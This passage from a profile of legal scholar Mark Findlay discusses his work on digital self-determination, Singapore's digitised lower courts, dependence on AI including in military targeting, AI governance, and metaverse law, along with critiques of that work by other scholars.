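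Findlay proposes to address the bargaining problem by giving the strongest party the most duties. *Driving Digital Self-determination* builds on a Swiss government report of March 2022 and the centre's own case study of open finance. The organisation with the most power over the data would have to identify everyone with an interest in it and manage a register of them. Those who hold or use the data would have to explain what they do with it and log that they have done so. The parties could appoint a data steward to check compliance, and would try to settle conflicts by sharing information and compromising. The state would monitor the arrangement and could step in to support it if needed.

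This is a better answer than an appeal to the platform's long-term interests, but the platform would still manage the register and write the log that others would use to judge it. The scheme also sets out no penalties, so if the platform ignores its duties, the driver depends on the state, and the scheme works only as well as the regulation behind it. For that reason, Findlay's occasional suggestion of moving away from legal rights seems unwise. A right to see one's data, enforceable by a regulator, would give the driver a fallback if negotiations failed.

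Later supporters have moved in this direction. Marcucci and Verhulst present digital self-determination as a complement to models based on consent, ownership and sovereignty, and they build on consent. The International Network on Digital Self-Determination's *Resources* include Findlay's papers and case studies on subjects such as migration, mobile money, education and disability. The idea has therefore spread well beyond the centre, though the case studies do not yet prove that a powerful company will give up control.

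### "AI in Community"

In June 2021 the centre brought much of this work together in an initiative called "AI in Community". According to Singapore Management University's *SMU’s Centre for AI and Data Governance launches new research* (2021), the initiative was modelled on Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It aimed to get developers to design AI with both the community and the paying client in mind. Findlay wanted communities involved at the important stages of creating and introducing a system, and used the early distrust of TraceTogether as an example of what could go wrong without them.

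The initiative's five areas were "kampong ethics" (from the Malay word for village), smart cities, digital self-determination, open finance and "positive surveillance". Benefits promised in the announcement included more helpful chatbots and ways for job applicants to correct false information that had led an AI system to reject them.

It is hard to say what the "AI in Community" initiative produced, because the Centre for AI and Data Governance lists no publications under that name. The closest title is *Robots in Community*, a September 2021 paper by Willow Wong and Findlay, but the list does not connect it to the initiative. Some of the work predated the initiative, including Remolina and Findlay's framework, which appeared two months before the launch. "AI in Community" may have been mainly a common label for research already under way, and there is no published evidence that it changed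 a particular AI system.

### Courts on a screen

Findlay combined his technology research with his earlier work on criminal justice in a study of Singapore's courts. *Digitised Justice* (Loo and Findlay, 2022) starts from Doreen McBarnet's 1981 argument, about courts in Scotland, that the law had created two tiers of justice. The higher courts displayed due process to the public, while the lower courts dealt with 98 per cent of cases and offered much less of it. People justified the difference by saying that minor offences were too trivial for full procedure and too simple to need lawyers. McBarnet replied that the cases looked simple partly because there were no lawyers to contest them.

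Loo and Findlay also use Pat Carlen's description of magistrates' courts as a theatre of the absurd, where the layout of the room, the speed of business and the professionals' language prevent defendants from taking part. They argue that a screen can add another barrier, especially for someone unfamiliar with the technology.

Singapore's lower courts, called the State Courts, hear about 99 per cent of its criminal cases. In January and February 2017, 810 of 851 convictions (about 95 per cent) followed guilty pleas. Except in capital cases, defendants have no right to a publicly funded lawyer, which can affect how they plead. In one case, the High Court quashed the conviction of a man sentenced to nine years in prison and six strokes of the cane for possessing cannabis for trafficking. He had pleaded guilty under heavy pressure, partly because he could not afford a lawyer for a trial.

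Loo and Findlay fear that digital systems will depersonalise justice by removing human contact, and routinise it by reducing decisions to a fixed set of options. Their first example is a bill-payment machine where people accused of some minor traffic offences can plead guilty without speaking to a lawyer or anyone at the court, even when the offence carries up to three months in prison. Their second is a system that helps defendants draft a plea for a lighter sentence by answering standard questions, after which a lawyer reviews the draft in a one-hour consultation. They also worry that future software could learn from past practice which cases to treat as trivial, and that defendants would find this hard to challenge.

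The two examples show how a defendant can lose a chance to get advice, but they do not show whether the outcomes are worse. Loo and Findlay note that Singapore does not publish figures on guilty pleas or unrepresented defendants in the State Courts, and they do not compare people who used the machines with people who went to court. Some motorists may reasonably prefer using a machine to taking a day off work. The concern about software that learns is a forecast, since the plea machine and the drafting system offer fixed choices.

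They propose giving defendants more power over their data through digital self-determination. This fits a criminal court less well than a delivery platform, because the accused has not agreed to be prosecuted and cannot opt out. A more direct protection would be to require legal advice before anyone pleads guilty to an offence that carries a prison sentence.

Researchers at Findlay's former university later raised a similar concern after consulting people who work in the justice system. In the University of Sydney's *Digital courts risk deepening inequality* (2026), Associate Professor McKay warns of two-tier justice unless designers put people at the centre. The professionals consulted strongly supported more high-quality video links, including in regional community hubs, as long as the technology did not replace essential human contact.

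## What has Findlay done since the directorship ended?

Findlay's research fellowship at Singapore Management University was due to run until the end of 2023, and he probably left then. *AI Dependencies and Cultures of Convenience* (2024), the announcement of a webinar he chaired that April, lists only honorary posts in Britain for him. It was published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), a research institute in London. Findlay has done much of his recent work through BIICL, first on people's growing dependence on AI and then on law for virtual worlds.

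### Present posts

Findlay is an honorary fellow of the law school at Edinburgh, where he studied criminology in 1978–79. The University of Edinburgh gives his title as "Honorary Fellow", while BIICL's *Law and Change* gives it as "Honorary Professorial Fellow". The difference matters little, since such posts are usually unpaid and carry few fixed duties. He already held an honorary position at Edinburgh while he was director. ISLC's *Mark Findlay*, a profile from those years by a research centre at the University of Milan, lists honorary positions there and at York University, the Australian National University and the University of New South Wales.

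Findlay was an Honorary Senior Research Fellow at BIICL while he ran the Singapore centre, and an Honorary Senior Fellow in 2023 and 2024. He is now a Distinguished Fellow. He has organised webinars and helped to launch a research initiative there.

According to his BIICL profile, Findlay holds a "Visiting Global Professorship" in the School of Social Sciences and Technology at the Technical University of Munich, and teaches there and at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok.

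Findlay co-edited *The Elgar Companion to Regulating AI and Big Data in Emerging Economies*, the handbook he had under contract in 2020, which came out in 2023. He has also edited a Routledge book series on how crises change the law and how law can bring about change.

### Depending on AI

The Routledge series grew out of a programme called "Law and Change", which Findlay ran with Eva Lein, the director of BIICL's comparative law centre. In April 2021 the two moderated CAIDG's *Law and Change in a Pandemic World* (2021), a seminar on the pandemic's effects on rights and regulation. CAIDG's *Law and Change Series* lists three more sessions over the next fourteen months, on social media, gig work and smart cities. For the last session, the organisers made a point typical of Findlay, that developing "smart" cities, which use AI and share data on a large scale, often damages established neighbourhoods.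 They wanted planners to use the same technology to strengthen trust and a sense of identity among neighbours.

Dependence was already a theme of the October 2021 session on social media, which began with the observation that the pandemic had made people rely on the platforms even more. Findlay made it the subject of a January 2023 paper, *Depending on AI*. It was discussed again in the "Law and Change" webinars in April 2024, with AI in warfare as the case study.

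In its 2024 announcement, BIICL argued that chatbots and connected devices save people effort, and that a culture of convenience makes people depend on the technology. Regulators had recently taken an interest in reducing the risks, but BIICL thought hardly anyone was weighing the drawbacks of this dependence against its benefits. It gave war as a troubling example, because armies were already fighting with drones and using digital tracing to find targets. The four speakers, academics from Lyon, Essex, Brussels and Surrey, were asked whether international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, could adapt, and what regulation could offer beyond ethics, responsibility and safety.

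Suppose an officer receives a daily list of targets from software that tracks phones. At first the staff check every name. The checks seldom find a mistake and the lists get longer, so the staff check less, and after a few years nobody has the time or the skill to check properly. The law requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians. The officer still approves each strike, so a human is formally in control, but in practice the software now makes that distinction.

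Dependence is a good name for this problem, but convenience explains it less well in war than in daily life. Armies adopt fast targeting mainly because they fear losing to an enemy that has it. Someone who decides that a chatbot is making them lazy can easily stop using it, but an army that gives up fast targeting alone may suffer badly. Warning people about convenience will therefore do little in war, where any limits probably have to come from agreements between states.

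The kind of dependence also matters. Hospitals reasonably depend on electricity, but they keep generators, and staff notice at once when the power fails. Dependence on AI is worrying when people can no longer tell that the system is wrong, or can no longer do the work without it. Regulators could test for both, for instance by requiring organisations to show periodically that their staff can still do the work unaided.

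### Ethics with law behind it

In *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?*, Hirdaramani interviewed Findlay for GovInsider, a news site about technology in government. The interview seems to date from early 2023, when ChatGPT had just passed 100 million users. Findlay said governments could no longer rely on ethical principles and the goodwill of companies. He said that states and companies had shared data on a huge scale during the pandemic, and that many of the protections people expected from ethical practice "just disappeared". He thought countries were moving towards "ethics plus", or ethical frameworks backed by stronger legal controls.

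He thought chatbots made this more urgent, because people were "shovelling data" into them without knowing where their questions went or how companies were profiling them. If companies sold those profiles to advertisers, users could expect a barrage of marketing.

Findlay also expected Asian societies to start questioning whether ethical frameworks were enough on their own. Because Asia does not lead in developing software, he thought its governments might assert themselves through regulation instead, basing their rules on local ethics. Buddhist countries might put more weight on compassion than on rights, and Malaysia and Singapore might stress community solidarity, or the kampong spirit.

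Singapore has not moved far in this direction. At the time of the interview, its media development authority was promoting AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies use to test their systems for qualities such as fairness, robustness and explainability. Singapore's approach was still largely voluntary in 2025, according to Allen and colleagues. The forecast was more accurate for the European Union, whose AI Act, still a draft held up by arguments over chatbots when Findlay spoke, became law in 2024.

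The interview does not address a problem with local ethics, which is that the government will usually decide what a country's ethics are. Compassion and solidarity are attractive values, but an official can cite solidarity when refusing a citizen who wants to keep data private. A right protects that citizen better because it holds against the community as well as against companies. Hirdaramani raises the more practical objection that companies will face higher costs if every country has its own standards.

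Findlay's criticism of AI Verify is more convincing. He called it a good starting point but perhaps too "top down", because a company can test a finished product without its developers ever having thought about ethics. He also warned that irresponsible companies could choose to be tested only on what they did well. Any voluntary test has this weakness, and a fairly simple remedy is to fix the list of tests and publish the results in full.

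The interview ends with digital self-determination. Findlay argued that data subjects have more power than they realise, because companies would collapse if people stopped producing data. His example was Apple's decision to let iPhone users opt out of tracking, which analysts expected to cost Facebook's owner, Meta, US$10 billion. The sum shows how much the data is worth, but the users had not organised themselves. Apple had offered them all the choice at once, and without it each of them would have had little effect. Hirdaramani also cited workers in Amsterdam who successfully sued Uber for lack of transparency, but they depended on a court. Both cases suggest that data subjects need a powerful ally before they can negotiate.

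### Virtual worlds and "new law"

Findlay's main book since leaving Singapore is about the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds in which people act through digital identities. The subject is relevant to criminology. According to the University of Edinburgh profile, virtual worlds other than games have no courts, police or prisons, so anyone interested in social order has to rethink how it comes about, a question that matters particularly to people who study discrimination and vulnerability.

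In *Governing the Metaverse*, Findlay (2025) contrasts virtual worlds with "realspace", his word for the physical world. According to the publisher's description, he argues that regulators cannot reproduce the laws and markets of realspace in virtual worlds, and he objects to treating the metaverse as an outpost for private property and trade. He prefers a "new law" that helps communities form and govern themselves. He had made a similar point in an endorsement for Edward Elgar's *Research Handbook of Metaverse and Law*, writing that the collapse of time and space disrupts ideas such as sovereignty and jurisdiction.

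Virtual land is a good example of what he objects to. BIICL's *Law Goes Virtual*, which launched a research initiative with Findlay as one of its two contacts, asks whether someone who buys property in the metaverse is buying real estate or just a picture made of pixels. Virtual plots are scarce only because the company that runs the world limits their number, whereas nobody can make more physical land. The buyer gets an entry in the company's database, and if the company closes the world, the plot is gone. If lawmakers treat the plot as land, they protect a shortage that the company created to sell plots. In 2017, Findlay had criticised property based on scarcity, and that criticism applies especially well to virtual worlds.

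He also has a social reason for resisting property. Many young people go into virtual worlds to try out an identity or find a community that they cannot have where they live. Enclosure historically meant fencing off common land for private use, and BIICL asks whether law can bring order to the metaverse without enclosing it in the same way. Under "new law", members of such a community would help decide who may join, how they treat one another and what happens to their data. The law would make that possible, whereas ordinary law would mostly apply only after somebody claimed ownership or was harmed.

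This picture is appealing but leaves out a good deal. A community that governs itself can bully its members or keep out people it dislikes, so somebody must be able to overrule it. Property also has uses, since a designer who sells virtual clothes for a living will want protection against copying, which an open commons does not obviously provide.

### Are virtual worlds really separate?

Oren Perez, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has made the most developed criticism of the book. Perez (2026), in *The Metaverse Is Not a Place Apart*, calls it ambitious and timely but thinks its two main ideas, "the metaverse" and "new law", need much more explanation.

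Perez first objects to the contrast with realspace, which he says Findlay's own analysis keeps undermining. Virtual worlds run on physical equipment, company-designed platforms, AI systems and flows of data. Outside legal institutions already affect them, and they can harm people in the ordinary world. He concludes that there is no separate realm in need of a separate law, and that lawyers face a mixed system in which law, software, company rules and public oversight keep changing one another.

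Perez is right about this, and BIICL nearly concedes it. In its launch statement, BIICL accepts that almost everything that happens in virtual space still involves people and machines located somewhere in real space, and replies only that change is rapid. But rapid change doesn't remove those locations. When someone stalks a woman through a virtual world, she is frightened in her own home, the stalker is in some country, and the company has an office where a court can send an order. The case may be slow, and countries may disagree about who should hear it, but the same problems arise with telephone fraud.

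The objection does not defeat Findlay's case against property, however. Whether virtual land should count as land is a question about what the law ought to protect, and it arises in both mixed and separate systems. The argument for "new law" would be stronger if it rested on that question rather than on virtual worlds being separate.

The second objection is more serious. Perez says that Findlay does not explain where the authority of "new law" would come from when several kinds of rule apply at once. Suppose the members of a virtual community vote to expel someone for harassment. The vote has no effect until the platform's software blocks the account. The company's terms may reserve that decision for its own staff, and a national court may later order the company to let the person back in. The members, the company and the court each have some authority, and anyone proposing a new kind of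 law has to say whose decision counts. "Inclusive and collaborative governance", one of the ideas in Findlay's *Governing the Metaverse*, describes a good way to reach a decision, but it does not settle what happens when the company ignores that decision.

Perez's own answer is rather abstract. He wants a legal theory in which rules come in layers, other rules can override them, and no layer has decisive control. That describes the situation well but would not tell the expelled member where to appeal. It may also understate the company's power, since whoever runs the servers can shut the world down.

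Others have begun to design the kind of mixed system Perez describes, but for AI agents rather than virtual worlds. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every AI system and data asset as a legal object tied to an identifiable person or company. Software would check each action against the relevant law as it happened. This answers the question about authority much more directly than "new law" does, because somebody is always responsible. But it does so by extending legal ownership further into the digital world, which Findlay wants to avoid.

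BIICL also describes its initiative more cautiously now than it did at the launch. The launch statement opened with the line "The old is dying and the new cannot be born" and said that law's claims to relevance were weakening by the day. BIICL now presents the aim as helping law to remain effective and legitimate, and says that existing concepts such as ownership and jurisdiction are under strain. Some of the change may be due to different authors. The four concept notes BIICL lists for the initiative are all by other researchers at the institute, on subjects such as human rights in business and how law can stimulate innovation.

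### *Governing Virtual Wonderland*

Findlay's next book on the subject, *Governing Virtual Wonderland* (Findlay, Halim and Schönborn, 2026), collects short essays by younger writers with long experience of digital environments, using *Alice in Wonderland* as a guiding metaphor. The publisher scheduled it for May 2026. The contributors ask who they are online and who decides what is possible there. They also look at how identities change from one platform to another and how communities make their own norms.

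The collection follows from Findlay's earlier work, in which he had long argued that the people affected by a technology should help to govern it. It could also supply some of the evidence "new law" lacks that self-government can work, through accounts of how a community made a rule and got people to keep it. The essays were commissioned, though, from writers who know these worlds well. People who left a virtual world after a bad experience may see its rules differently, and they are harder to find.

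One of the book's themes, how design choices quietly limit what users can do, supports Perez. Designers who decide whether a user can block a stranger or leave a room unseen are already making rules for the people on the platform, and they do so from realspace.
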